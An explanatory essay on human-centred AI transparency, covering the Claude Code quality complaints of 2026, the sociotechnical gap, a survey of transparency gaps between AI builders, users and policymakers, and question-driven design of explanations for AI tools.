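# Human-centred AI transparency and the gap between model builders and users

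## What transparency means and why builders and users see different systems

AI transparency is the effort to give people the information they need to understand an AI system. Research on *human-centred* transparency judges that information by whether a particular person comes to understand the system well enough for what they have to do. The research responds to the fact that technical people produce most of the information about AI systems and largely write it for each other, as *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) points out.

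A case from 2026 shows this mismatch. In March, users of Claude Code, a tool from the AI company Anthropic that uses an AI model to write and edit software for programmers, began to complain that it had got worse. Anthropic's engineers investigated, but at first they could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation in user feedback, and neither their own use of the tool nor their internal tests reproduced the problem.

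Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* confirmed the users' complaints and traced the problems to three separate changes. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default "reasoning effort", which governs how long the model works before answering, from high to medium because the screen sometimes seemed to freeze at the high setting. On March 26, engineers shipped code to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for over an hour. A bug repeated the clearing at every later turn, so the tool kept losing the record of why it had made its earlier edits. On April 16, the company added an instruction to keep final answers under 100 words unless the task needed more, which hurt the quality of the code. Engineers had undone or fixed all three changes by April 20. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) explains that people's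 descriptions of the problem barely matched because each change had reached different users at different times.

Users and engineers needed different information. A programmer who came back from lunch in late March to a tool that kept repeating itself needed to know that a session left idle for an hour would malfunction until they started a new one. The engineers needed specific examples they could reproduce, because two unrelated internal experiments were hiding the bug from them. A flawless technical description of the model would have helped neither group. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) commented that the complaints had real causes, but in the software around the models.

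### Defining transparency

Liao and Wortman Vaughan (2023), in *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs*, define transparency as enabling the relevant people to form an appropriate understanding of what a model or system can do, its limits, how it works, and how to use or control its outputs. (LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots and Claude Code.) Smith and colleagues start from a more familiar definition, the degree to which stakeholders can see and understand a system's design, development and deployment. The two definitions overlap a good deal, but the familiar one describes a property of the system, so a company could claim progress just by publishing more. Under Liao and Wortman Vaughan's definition, publishing more improves transparency only if it helps readers understand the system.

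What counts as "appropriate" depends on the use, and someone who generates poems for fun needs very little information about the generator. Liao and Wortman Vaughan also want transparency to lower people's trust whenever a system does not deserve it, whereas technology companies have often treated transparency as a way to build trust. They concede that the field has no agreed definition of transparency, and that theirs covers only the disclosure of information, not the social and relational sides that other scholars study.

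Their definition takes in two kinds of understanding. *Functional understanding* is knowing what a system can and cannot do and how to use it. A programmer who knows that higher effort gives better code and slower answers has it. *Mechanistic understanding* is knowing how the system produces its outputs. An engineer has it who knows that Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation history, and that deleting this reasoning leaves the model with no record of its own plan. The distinction is older than language models. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld, in *Mechanistic Versus Functional Understanding*, apply it to natural and artificial things alike, setting explanations by parts and causal processes against explanations by functions and goals. (Their "functional" is about what a thing is for, which is a little narrower than what a product can do.)

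Whether someone needs functional or mechanistic understanding depends on their goal at the time, so assigning the first to users and the second to builders works only up to a point. A company deciding whether to build on a model mostly wants to know what it can do, while a person harmed by an automated decision may well want to know how the system reached it.

### The people involved and the layers of a system

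Take a search engine that answers in sentences written by a language model. At least five groups have a stake in it:

- Builders develop the model or make the product. They need to find faults and judge whether the thing is ready to release.
- Businesses that adopt a model have to decide whether it suits their purpose, where to use it and how to adapt it. One that turns the model into a product becomes a builder too.
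- End-users, who plan a trip or research a report with the search engine, need to know how far to rely on an answer and how to get a better one.
- Affected people may never touch the product. A public figure whose life the search engine summarises is one, and so is a patient whose doctor consults an AI system.
- Regulators and outside auditors need evidence that the deployed product meets a standard.

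Builders and users overlap. A writer who tries out different instructions to a model is a user doing some of a builder's work, and readers of the resulting article also depend on the model, perhaps without knowing it. Some needs call for a person rather than a better screen or document. *Comparing Socio-technical Design Principles with Guidelines for Human-centered AI* (2026) argues that users who cannot make sense of an output should be able to ask a human expert, such as a data analyst or developer.

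A language model is a program that estimates, from the text so far, which word or piece of a word comes next. Its builders train it by adjusting billions of internal numbers until the estimates fit an enormous body of text. During training, the model picks up the ability to summarise, translate or repair code without anyone programming in those tasks. Further training or a differently worded request can bring out an ability or suppress it. Liao and Wortman Vaughan adopt the term "capability unpredictability" to describe how even a model's creators cannot fully anticipate what it will do with an input until they try it. The same request can also produce different answers on different occasions.

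Models have improved a great deal since they wrote that in 2023, but the difficulty remains. Anthropic tested the 100-word limit for several weeks before shipping it and saw no loss of quality. A broader set of tests, run during the investigation, then showed a 3% drop on one of them. The company also checked whether its models could have caught the idle-session bug in code review. Claude Opus 4.7 found it when given all the relevant code, but its immediate predecessor, Opus 4.6, did not. So even a narrow question like "can it find this bug?" can't be answered without specifying the model version and the code it was given.

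Users also rarely deal with a model directly. They use a system with three layers. The *base model* is the general-purpose text predictor produced by the main training. An *adapted model* is a base model that someone has trained further on specialised examples or human ratings, or given standing written instructions. The *application* is the product around it, with its settings, memory, filters and connections to other services. Different companies may be responsible for each layer, and a change to any layer can alter what the user sees.

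Under this scheme, Anthropic's word limit changed the adapted model, while the lower default and the idle-session bug belonged to the application. None of the three changed the base model, but programmers had no way to see that. The word limit also arrived on the same day as Opus 4.7, so anyone who noticed a difference that week could have attributed it to the new model.

People who confuse the layers also look at the wrong evidence. An auditor checking whether a search engine meets a standard learns little from tests of the base model, since the finished product also relies on search results, filters and extra instructions. People can also place their trust at different levels: the model, the application, one of its functions, or just the company's brand.

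### Why a wrong picture persists

Everyone who uses a system has some picture of what it does and how it works, which researchers call a *mental model*. People form these models from experience, advertising, news stories and the look of the product. With chatbots, fluent language also encourages people to credit the software with human qualities and expect it to behave like a person.

A good mental model is accurate and complete. Liao and Wortman Vaughan cite the design researcher Donald Norman, who observed that people's mental models tend instead to be incomplete and unstable, to favour simple rules, and to mix up different parts of a system. "Claude got dumber" is a simple rule of this sort that treats three layers as one, but it was a reasonable summary of what people were experiencing.

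Correcting such a mental model is harder than forming one from scratch, because what people already believe affects which information they look for and how they interpret it. Liao and Wortman Vaughan add that an established mental model is often difficult to shift even when its owner knows of contrary evidence. Their support for this is thin (they cite a 2006 study of anxiety and anger about computers), but there is another reason to expect it with language models. The same request can produce a good answer today and a bad one tomorrow, so people can dismiss almost any surprise as bad luck. Anthropic's engineers were in a similar position when the first complaints came in.

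This limits what a notice or a manual can do. Anthropic had announced the lower default inside the product, and after the first complaints it added notices at startup and a more visible control. Most users stayed on medium. They may have read the notices and been content with the setting, or they may never have taken the notices in. A test of transparency has to establish which, and usage figures alone are not enough to do that.

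### The sociotechnical gap

Better notices would help, but according to an older argument, no design will ever fit its users completely. The argument comes from computer-supported cooperative work (CSCW), the study of how people use computers to work together. In *The Intellectual Challenge of CSCW*, Ackerman (2000) described a divide between the help that designers know people need in dealing with one another and the help that software can give. Ackerman called this the social-technical gap, and it is now also commonly called the *sociotechnical gap*.

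Ackerman's main example was online privacy. At the time, the World Wide Web Consortium was working on a standard called P3P, under which a browser would compare a website's privacy practices with preferences the user had set beforehand. This approach fits poorly with how people actually share information. A lecturer may give a home phone number freely to colleagues and hide it from all students, but make an exception without hesitation for an excellent undergraduate who needs a consultation. To do the same in software, the lecturer would have to sort every possible recipient and piece of information into categories, and then remember to enter the exception. P3P already described privacy along eight dimensions, and its designers had dropped others, such as how long a site might keep the data, because they seemed nearly unmanageable.

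People draw very fine distinctions, move between roles without announcing it, and often leave their intentions vague on purpose, but software needs the distinctions spelled out and the roles declared. People's needs also keep shifting, so a system that fits them today may not fit next year.

Ackerman rejected the explanation that designers don't understand people well enough, arguing that researchers in the field knew their systems needed more flexibility and still could not build it. *Sociotechnical Challenges of Machine Learning in Healthcare and Social Welfare* (2026) calls this a "more generous reading of technologists" than the usual one, but judges both accounts incomplete. For example, neither covers cases in which users lack information because a company kept it secret or hurried to release, with no technical barrier to sharing it.

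Ackerman granted that people will adapt to the technology, but thought designers should not force them to. Ackerman also could not rule out that a new technique would close the gap, and named neural networks, the family of programs that includes language models, as a candidate. But after at least 20 years of failed attempts, Ackerman proposed treating the gap as lasting until someone proved otherwise.

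Language models handle vague and incomplete requests far better than anything available in 2000. *Speculating About Multi-user Conversational Interfaces and LLMs* (2024) suggests that they could help bridge the gap in group discussions, at the risk of someone's voice being overridden. Still, the Claude Code case suggests that much of the rigidity has moved into the product around the model. A company has to pick one default effort level for users who variously want speed or quality, and one word limit for tasks that may need a line or a page.

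Flexibility also makes it harder for makers to list what a system does, as they can for a program with fixed menus. For general-purpose models, Liao and Xiao (2023), in *Rethinking Model Evaluation as Narrowing the Socio-Technical Gap*, treat the gap as a question of whether, and how far, one model can satisfy human needs across many uses, and they want model evaluations to answer it. Ehsan, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *Charting the Sociotechnical Gap in Explainable AI*, add that AI makes the technical side of the gap harder to map because the systems are opaque and their behaviour varies. Like Ackerman, who settled for partial remedies, they accept that nobody will bridge the gap permanently, and they argue for understanding where it is widest.

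### What a builder can offer

Liao and Wortman Vaughan's roadmap starts from the same acceptance that no single solution will serve everyone. It reviews four established approaches (documentation, evaluation results, explanations and statements of uncertainty) and asks of them who the information is for, what that person wants to do with it, and which layer it describes. It also calls for research on telling people when a model has changed and what the change means for them, which is what Claude Code's users were missing three years later. Smith and colleagues, who surveyed users, builders and policymakers, work with a longer list of 13 kinds of information, and Ehsan and colleagues look beyond the model to the workplace around it. Between them, these authors cover most of what a builder can provide:

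- Documentation sets out what a model is for, how its builders made it and where it falls short.
- Published evaluation results report how well a model or a finished product did on particular tests, ideally broken down by groups of people and conditions of use.
- An explanation gives reasons for a single output, or for the way a model behaves in general.
- Links to sources let readers check an answer against the material behind it.
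- A statement of uncertainty, whether a percentage, a highlight or a hedged sentence, warns people how likely an answer is to be wrong.
- Labels and usage limits let people know that they are dealing with AI and which uses the builder advises against.
- A change notice covers what is different since the last time someone used the product.
- Means of recourse give affected people a way to challenge an outcome.
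- With a record of colleagues' use, which Ehsan and colleagues call *social transparency*, a worker can look up who acted on the system's earlier advice, what they did, when and why.

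## What users want to know and what they say they get

Between October 2025 and April 2026, Smith and colleagues asked 400 people which of these remedies they care about and which they think they already have. The sample included 250 end-users of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code), 94 builders, and 56 policymakers, including people who advise on AI rules. Respondents came from 27 countries, but about two-thirds lived in the United States or South Africa.

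The survey covered 13 features. Users may come across six of them while using a product: labels on AI-generated material, plain-language explanations, confidence indicators, limits on what the system is for, links to sources, and the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a company gives its model, such as Anthropic's 100-word limit. The other seven concern the company and how it runs the system: training data, public documentation, reports on social and environmental impact, independent audits, benchmark results, privacy information, and a way to challenge an output.

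Respondents picked the two things that mattered most to them when using AI tools. End-users, builders and policymakers all most often chose being able to trust that the output is accurate and protecting personal data. End-users picked accuracy more often than the others did, builders cared more than end-users about how the system works, and policymakers put more weight on knowing that an output came from AI. In a focus group, one end-user wanted sources "so that we can make sure that the information is accurate". In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a poll of 1,036 US adults, only 20% said it is easy to verify whether information from AI is accurate.

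### How the gap score works

Respondents rated the importance of each feature from 1 to 5. They also answered yes, no or don't know when asked whether the AI tool they had used last, or one they used regularly, provided it. Smith and colleagues converted the importance ratings to a scale from 0 to 100, on which a rating of 1 becomes 0 and a rating of 3 becomes 50. Availability is the percentage of yes answers among all yes and no answers. The gap score is importance minus availability.

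End-users' average rating across the 13 features was about 4.28 on a scale of 1 to 5, which converts to 82 on a scale of 0 to 100. Their average for availability was 47%, a gap of 35 points.

| | End-users | Builders | Policymakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance (0 to 100) | 82 | 84 | 83 |
| Availability | 47% | 65% | 60% |
| Gap | 35 | 19 | 23 |
| Current practice reflects their needs "very well" | 28% | 53% | 49% |
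| Aware of model cards | 32% | 76% | 70% |
| Aware of system cards | 29% | 73% | 68% |

The gaps in this table come from subtracting one average from the other. Smith and colleagues give slightly different gaps of 35 for end-users, 17 for builders and 22 for policymakers in their main text, and 35.6, 19.4 and 23.0 in a chart note. They do not explain the discrepancy. In every version the end-users' gap is about twice the builders', and a difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The policymakers' place in the middle is much less certain, because with only 56 of them the margin of error is larger than the difference between their gap and the builders'.

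All three groups rated the features about equally important, so the comparison between them is mainly about availability. The lowest average importance rating any group gave a feature was 3.97 out of 5. The ratings may be high partly because respondents could call all 13 features important without having to choose between them.

A gap score of zero also does not mean that everybody has what they want. If every end-user's tool offered every feature, availability would be 100% and the gap would be minus 18. The score is good for comparing groups or features, but a gap of 35 points does not mean that 35% of needs are unmet.

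A bigger problem is that the researchers left people who answered "don't know" out of the availability figure. Of the 400 respondents, 121 could not say whether independent audits were available, 112 could not say whether information about training data was, and 97 were unsure about documentation. For the user-facing features, the number was between 10 and 35. Suppose 30 out of 100 people answer yes, 30 no and 40 "don't know". The survey's method puts availability at 50%, although only 30 people think they have the feature. Smith and colleagues left these answers out because "don't know" can mean several things, such as that someone never looked. But if the aim is to learn whether information reaches people, it has also failed to reach those who never came across it, and on that view the survey probably understates the gaps for audits and training data.

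### What people miss most

Confidence indicators had a gap of 55 points among end-users, 29 among builders and 30 among policymakers. Given the range of the importance ratings, the end-user gap implies that between 19% and 39% of the end-users who answered yes or no thought their tool had such an indicator. Training data and system prompts also had some of the largest gaps in all three groups.

Other gaps varied more by group. The smallest was 7 points for builders (privacy information), 4 points for policymakers (sources) and 20 points for end-users (usage limits). The end-users' smallest gap was larger than the builders' average gap across all features.

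The gap for public documentation was 38 among end-users, even though companies publish a lot of it as model cards and system cards (documents that describe a model or product, its tests and its limits). About seven in ten end-users had not heard of either, so the documents don't help them. Those who knew of system cards rated their usefulness at 69 out of 100, while builders rated it at 80.

### Whether the pattern reflects builders' power

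Smith and colleagues call the difference in availability a "power signal". They interpret it to mean that builders have more say over which transparency features companies make, so the features suit builders. They draw on Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, who argued in *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) that methods for interpreting models often have no stated audience, so they make most sense to the people who build them. Suresh and colleagues also thought that people in power tend to support goals that serve their own interests, which would leave everyone else's needs until last.

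This may well be true, but the survey did not measure anyone's influence, and other explanations fit its results at least as well. One is that builders know where to look for information. Smith and colleagues make this point about privacy information, which 80% of builders and 66% of end-users said their tool provided. Much of it is in policies and settings panels, which technical people find and interpret more easily.

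The policymakers' answers also favour this explanation. They don't design chatbots, yet 70% of them knew about model cards and their average gap was close to the builders'. Some of them have power over companies through regulation. But reading documents is also part of their job, and the researchers recruited this group mainly through their own professional networks, so they probably reached more people who already follow AI transparency.

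Builders may also have had different products in mind from users. A programmer who uses a model through a developer platform can see settings and technical pages that don't appear in a consumer chatbot. Each respondent answered about their own tool, so the tools themselves could explain a difference between the groups.

It is also unclear how much power these builders have. The 94 include people who put generative AI into a product, and someone who does that with another company's model may have no influence over what that company publishes. Smith and colleagues' account of recruitment doesn't clarify this, because they report in the main text that they found most builders through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants, but in an appendix that they found most through personal networks. They accept that power is a weaker explanation for confidence indicators, training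 data and system prompts, which builders also miss.

Comparing respondents by technical skill could help explain why end-users see fewer features than builders do. If end-users who write code see as many features as builders, knowing where to look is probably the main cause. Smith and colleagues put 126 of the 400 respondents in a high-skill group and list this comparison among their methods, but do not report the result.

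These answers depend on what people believe about their tools, and beliefs about AI can be very inaccurate. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports on a July 2026 survey of 5,154 US adults, in which 82% of daily AI users said they understood the basics of how AI works. When asked to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, daily users got 49% right and adults in general got 48%. Regular use evidently doesn't teach people much about these systems, so some of the confident answers about availability, whether yes or no, may be wrong.

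The survey is decent evidence that end-users think they get less, but weak evidence about why. Power and know-how could both contribute, since someone at each company decided to put the information where mostly technical people would find it. A builder who wants to fix the problem still needs to know whether a feature is missing or users can't find it, because a missing feature has to be built, while one they can't find has to be moved or rewritten.

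### How priorities change with the task

Because abstract ratings of 13 features give builders little help in deciding which to display, Smith and colleagues gave respondents scenarios and had them choose the three most useful features in each. In the first scenario, everyone imagined asking a chatbot where the Magnetic North Pole is and learning that it moves every year, currently towards Siberia. They then saw possible additions to the answer, such as a link to a data centre in Kyoto or a statement that the chatbot was 96% confident. All three groups favoured sources, explanations and confidence. Among end-users, 72% chose sources, compared with 55% of policymakers and 48% of builders.

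End-users next imagined asking a chatbot what might cause a headache that had lasted more than four hours. Sources (74%) and explanations (66%) were still the most common choices, but the share choosing usage limits rose from 12% to 44%. It makes sense that people want to know when to stop relying on a chatbot if their health is at stake.

The higher stakes may not explain the whole jump, because the wording of the usage limit also changed. In the North Pole scenario, the limit was that the system "should only be used for educational study support", which is little help in finding the pole. In the headache scenario, the limit ruled out diagnosis and treatment and advised the user to consult a medical professional. Some respondents may have chosen it because it was the most useful medical advice on the list. A fairer test would change the stakes but keep the wording equally useful.

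The focus group tended to agree. The researchers picked its 20 end-users at random from survey respondents who had volunteered. Participants read about Maria, who asks a chatbot about chest pain that has lasted fifteen minutes. The chatbot suggests stress or indigestion and tells her to rest, but she is having a heart attack. She survives because her son, a nurse, takes her to hospital. Participants singled out usage limits as especially important in this case, but they already knew that the chatbot had been wrong, which a real user in Maria's position would not know.

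The builders' task was instead to choose a model to power a chatbot for their own customers. The share who picked at least one of the seven features about the company and its conduct rose from 56% to 77%. Policymakers, who imagined asking a chatbot about transparency standards for a briefing, made much the same choices as in the North Pole task. Smith and colleagues suggest that the briefing task still had policymakers judging a chatbot's answer, as any user would, rather than making a regulatory decision.

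What people want in general can also differ from what they choose for a specific question. Privacy was a top concern for end-users, yet only 11% put privacy information in their top three for the headache question. Only 9% chose the system prompt, but when *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) surveyed 109 end-users about system prompts in general, the great majority said they wanted transparency about them.

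These results are compatible. Someone asking a chatbot about a headache has little use for its standing instructions, but those instructions can explain why a product suddenly behaves differently. Neumann and colleagues describe how Anthropic's published prompts changed within months from allowing some creative writing with sexual or violent themes to prohibiting graphic content of this kind. A novelist affected by that change would have had good reason to read the prompt. A builder could reasonably keep the prompt off the main screen and still make it easy to find.

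### Sorting people by what they know and want to do

The policymakers who behaved like ordinary users illustrate a problem that Suresh and colleagues raised five years earlier. They argued that job titles and roles are too coarse for deciding what information people need. A doctor and a patient are both "consumers" of an AI diagnosis but need different things from it. Ranking people from novice to expert is no better, because it ignores what a patient has learned from living with a disease.

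Suresh and colleagues propose describing people by three kinds of knowledge. *Formal* knowledge is textbook theory, *instrumental* knowledge comes from using tools, and *personal* knowledge comes from experience. A person can have each kind of knowledge about machine learning, about the subject of the data (such as medicine or lending), and about the *milieu* (the physical and social setting in which the system operates).

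One of their examples is a mortgage applicant who lives in an area with a history of redlining, the practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods, often on racial lines. This person may know nothing about machine learning and little about credit scoring, but may know from experience how banks have treated the area. A survey that recorded the applicant only as an "end-user" or a "non-expert" would miss that knowledge. If the bank explains its refusal by saying that an income $3,000 higher would have secured the loan, it puts the burden on the applicant to change. Evidence that the system treats the neighbourhood unfairly would be far more useful to an applicant who wants to contest the refusal.

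The framework treats needs separately from knowledge, at three levels. At the top are two long-term goals, understanding the model and building trust in it. Below them are seven objectives:

- fixing or improving a model
- checking that it meets standards
- deciding how to act on an output
- justifying an action to someone else
- finding out how one's own data is used
- learning about a subject
- contesting a decision

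The bottom level consists of specific tasks, such as judging how reliable one prediction is. The same task can serve several objectives. A doctor might check a prediction before prescribing a treatment, and a lawyer might check it to challenge a decision. This is why Suresh and colleagues don't assign needs to roles. For example, engineers aren't the only people who need to debug a system, because the people affected by its errors are often the first to notice them.

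To see whether the scheme could describe existing research, they applied it to 58 papers on interpretable machine learning. Fixing a model and justifying an action each came up in 21 papers, with some covering both, but contesting a decision came up in only 7 and finding out how one's data is used in only 6. The papers all date from 2021 or earlier, before today's chatbots. Still, researchers paid strikingly little attention to personal data, given that all three groups in the 2026 survey put privacy near the top.

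The survey supports the part of the framework about needs. People in different jobs wanted much the same things from AI, and the choices of end-users and builders changed with their task. The survey cannot test the part about knowledge, because Smith and colleagues recruited and compared people by role. Roles are still useful, since builders cared more than end-users about how a system works. But a builder planning a product would learn more by asking what someone is trying to do than what their job title is.

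### When AI helps to decide about people

Smith and colleagues surveyed people who use AI systems, build them, or make policy about them. They did not ask separately about being subject to an AI system's decision, and larger surveys of the public suggest that being in that position changes what people want.

The clearest example is the label that tells people AI is involved. Only 7% of end-users put it in their top three for the headache question, and Smith and colleagues criticise recent disclosure laws for concentrating on such a narrow part of transparency. Chatbot users already know they are using AI, so the label tells them little, but people whose doctor or employer uses AI may not know it, and a label can be the first thing they need. Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*, a representative survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026, found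 that 46% were unsure whether their doctors or other providers had ever used AI in their care. It also found that 72% thought it extremely or very important that a provider tell them, and 56% wanted to know even if AI was only scheduling an appointment. The Rutgers survey found similar demand at work, with 76% wanting employers to disclose when AI evaluates workers or job applicants.

People's ranking of accuracy and explanation may reverse in the same way. In late 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) asked a representative sample of 3,513 UK residents about automated decisions that affect people. The researchers told them that AI systems often aim to be faster and more accurate than humans, but that it may not always be possible to explain a decision. Only 8% thought accuracy mattered more than an explanation. The end-users in Smith and colleagues' survey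 put accuracy first, but the two surveys asked different questions, so they don't contradict each other. A chatbot user can ignore a doubtful answer, whereas someone refused a loan can't ignore the refusal and needs grounds to challenge it.

When the Ada Lovelace Institute asked people in the UK what would make them more comfortable with AI, 61% chose information about how a system had reached a decision about them, 65% chose procedures for appealing decisions, and 72% chose laws and regulations. Yet only 18% had heard of AI being used to assess eligibility for welfare benefits, though this was already happening, and claimants who don't know that AI was involved have no reason to ask how it worked.

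## How designers turn users' questions into a choice of what to show

Surveys show what people want from AI in general, but they don't tell a builder what to put on a particular screen. A nurse with a list of high-risk patients and a claimant with a refusal letter may both want "an explanation" and mean different things by it. Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021), in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, propose that designers collect the questions people have about a system and let those questions decide what it shows. Their process has four steps:

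1. Designers ask future users what they would want to know about the system, why they would ask it, and what a good answer would look like.
2. They sort the questions by type and pick the types that matter most. They also list what people hope to achieve with the answers.
3. Designers and engineers match each type of question to information that the system can supply.
4. They draft a design, check it against the list of aims from step 2, preferably with users, and revise it.

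Builders often start from a technique they already know rather than from users' questions. Research on *explainable AI* (XAI), which develops methods for giving people reasons for a model's outputs, had produced hundreds of techniques by 2021. Yet one data scientist told Liao and colleagues that everyone talked about just two, LIME and SHAP. Both estimate how much each piece of input contributed to a prediction, which doesn't help someone who wants to know what data the model was trained on.

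### The XAI Question Bank

Designers can sort users' questions with the XAI Question Bank, a list of 50 questions that grew out of *Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020). Liao, Gruen and Miller started by reviewing the explanation methods then available and working out which question each could answer. They borrowed question types such as "why" and "what if" from older research on devices that respond to their surroundings, then added three factual categories covering a model's data, output and performance, for a total of nine.

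| Type of question | Example for a tool that flags patients at risk | Information that answers it |
|---|---|---|
| How | What does the tool take into account overall? | The main factors or rules in the whole model |
| Why | Why is this patient high-risk? | The factors behind this prediction, or similar patients with the same result |
| Why not | Why isn't this patient high-risk? | What would have to differ for the model to predict high risk |
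| How to change the result | What would bring the risk down? | Changes that would alter the prediction |
| How to keep the result | What could change without raising the risk? | The range within which the prediction stays the same |
| What if | What if the patient stopped smoking? | The new prediction after that change |
| Performance | On which patients does it work worse? | Test results, known limits, and the uncertainty of each prediction |
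| Data | Which patients did it learn from? | The source, size, coverage and likely biases of the training data |
| Output | What should I do with the score? | What the score covers and how to use it |

The researchers then interviewed 20 people who worked on designing AI products at IBM. Before seeing the list, each gave questions that users had asked or might ask. Of the 170 questions collected, 124 fitted the nine categories and 22 were too specific to one product to be useful elsewhere. The other 24 led to new entries, such as what a term means, how the system will change, and what other people's experience with it has been.

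The weakness of this method is that designers spoke for users. They came up with only three questions about changing a result or testing a "what if", and they repeatedly ranked performance last, partly because they thought accuracy figures would confuse people. But when a hospital team asked clinicians directly, six out of nine wanted to know how to change the result, and the end-users in Smith and colleagues' survey put accuracy first. The products differed, which may explain some of the disagreement, but a team that relies on its designers' memories could easily leave out something users care about.

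### A hospital tool from first questions to screen

In 2020, a technology company was working with a large hospital to develop a tool that predicted which patients were at risk of events such as an unplanned hospital stay. The tool used a neural network trained mainly on insurance claims from Medicare, the US public health programme for older people. Doctors and nurses would use the predictions to plan care. Liao and colleagues tried out their process by joining the team.

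For step 1, the team interviewed nine doctors and research nurses, four from the company and five from the hospital. The interviewers asked how participants already assessed risk, had them imagine an AI system that could help, and then asked what they would want to know about it. The interviews produced 54 questions. One participant asked why a patient was at risk, what had worked for similar patients, and which medical conditions the people in the training data had.

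In step 2, the team counted the questions of each type. All nine participants had asked why, six had asked how to reduce the risk, five had asked about data and four about performance. The performance questions were about the tool's limits, such as which patients it might work worse on, and none mentioned a standard accuracy measure.

The team also found five aims behind the questions. Participants wanted to notice things about a patient that weren't obvious, choose a next step, decide whether the patient needed more of their time, judge whether a particular prediction was reliable, and feel confident enough to use the tool. It helps to list these aims separately from the questions because one question can serve several aims, and "Why?" served four of the five.

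Step 3 produced four pieces of information:

- For "why", the team chose a ranked chart of the patient's risk factors, using a method for which it already had code.
- For "how to change the result", it chose an algorithm that finds the factors which would most alter the prediction if they were different.
- For data, it wrote a short summary of where the training data came from, whom it covered and what was missing.
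- For performance, it displayed a confidence level with each prediction, because the engineers doubted that a general description of the model's weak spots would be reliable or useful.

The clinicians can't really use the confidence level to answer their question. A nurse who wants to know which patients the tool works worse on is asking about groups, and a model can give wrong predictions with high confidence for a group that was rare in its training data.

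Step 4 caught a different mistake. The first draft listed factors to eliminate, and one of them was a past visit to the emergency department, which no nurse can undo. Checked against the aim of choosing a next step, the list was close to useless. One participant had warned that suggestions must be realistic: "I can't be like, calling everyone born in July". The engineers stopped the algorithm from suggesting factors that nobody can change. With advice from medical experts, the team then linked many of the others to something a clinician could do, so that "pneumonia risk" led to an order form for the vaccine and "smoking" to programmes that help people quit. (A change that lowers the model's score still may not lower the patient's actual risk, because the model learned from correlations.)

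The company kept the final system and the last round of user research confidential. The published case shows that the process improved a draft, but not that nurses understood the tool better or made better decisions with it.

### How designers and engineers share unfinished work

Step 3 depends on designers and engineers working closely together, but software companies are usually organised in a way that discourages this. Under a principle called *separation of concerns*, designers specify what the user will see, engineers build it, and each side keeps its details to itself. This works well for an ordinary to-do list but less well for one generated from the user's emails, because somebody has to decide which sentences count as tasks, and that decision affects both the training data and what appears on the screen.

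For *Human-AI Guidelines in Practice*, Subramonyam, Im and colleagues (2022) interviewed 21 designers, engineers, data scientists and managers at 14 organisations about this problem. One designer had to fit an AI team's finished set of content categories into a voice assistant, although the labels meant little to users. On another product, an engineer dismissed a very detailed design from colleagues without technical training as "garbage" because the software could not sensibly work that way.

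Some teams got round this by showing each other unfinished technical detail, which Subramonyam and colleagues call *leaky abstractions*. In programming, an abstraction hides complicated workings behind a simple front, and engineers normally treat a leak as a fault, but these teams leaked detail deliberately. A designer working on food recommendations wanted to tell people why the app had suggested something, so a data scientist wrote out the equations, explained how the model weighed each factor, and discussed what they still needed to learn from users. Another designer asked for a model that could recognise ten facial expressions. The engineers found that the model struggled with three of them, and they offered two others that it recognised well.

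Designers also shared rough storyboards, raw user data and videos of people trying the product with engineers. Teams waited to finalise their specifications until they had tested early versions together.

The evidence comes from participants' accounts of their own projects, and the researchers recruited them through university alumni, industry contacts and referrals. The researchers did not measure whether the products of this cooperation were easier to understand, and they could not tell whether a format that helped one team would help another. But the basic point is hard to dispute, since a designer who doesn't know how a recommendation came about can't explain it to anyone else.

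### Designing with another company's model

Many designers have no engineer to ask, because the model comes from another company. *Designerly Understanding* (Liao, Subramonyam and colleagues, 2023) studied how 23 designers, researchers and product managers coped with such a model. Twelve said they or their teams often used models from outside suppliers.

Each participant had up to 25 minutes to design a feature for a fictional microblogging site, where people were spreading misinformation by sharing articles they hadn't understood. The site had already paid for a model that summarises an article by picking out its three most important sentences. Participants received an adapted version of Microsoft's documentation for a real model of this kind, along with the model's summaries of 20 articles.

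Most of them (17) displayed a summary with each shared article. Seven explored ways to nudge people into understanding an article before they shared it, and four wanted to help people write a summary of their own. While they worked, they looked for information about the model for four reasons:

- to drop ideas that were too risky
- to treat some articles or summaries differently from others
- to tell end-users about the model's limits
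- to argue with colleagues about whether and how to use the model

The documentation was good for getting started, but it was too general for many of these decisions. It warned that accuracy might drop on conversations, lists and tables, but participants also wanted to know about long articles and opinion pieces. One decided, based on a guess from a few examples, not to summarise opinion pieces. Another could not tell what the warning against "high-impact scenarios" covered. The section on limits covered only accuracy, although an accurate summary can still ruin a design if it is too long. Thirteen participants asked how the model chose its sentences, twelve asked about its training data, and only five felt they understood the model well.

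Participants had little trouble reading the documentation but struggled to apply it to their own product and users, so Liao and colleagues don't attribute this difficulty to a lack of technical knowledge. Because no supplier can foresee every product, the researchers want designers to be able to test a model directly with their own examples and check their guesses about where it fails.

They had deliberately chosen a model with one narrow job. Nine participants or their teams had also explored general-purpose models such as GPT-3, but none could describe an established way of doing so. Anyone can now try a chatbot by typing a request, but it is much harder to tell from 20 good answers whether the next one will be good.

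### Starting from the person instead of the question

Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, offer a different way into the problem. Their framework asks who needs an explanation, what it should cover and how to deliver it:

- "Who" means one of four groups: developers, operators such as doctors, validators such as auditors, and subjects such as patients.
- "What" is a choice between explaining one prediction and explaining the whole model, and between its behaviour and its inner workings. Access to the model and the cost of computing narrow the options.
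- "How" is a choice of numbers, pictures, text or something interactive. For language models, text includes the reasoning that a model writes out, which can be persuasive without being faithful to how the model reached its answer.

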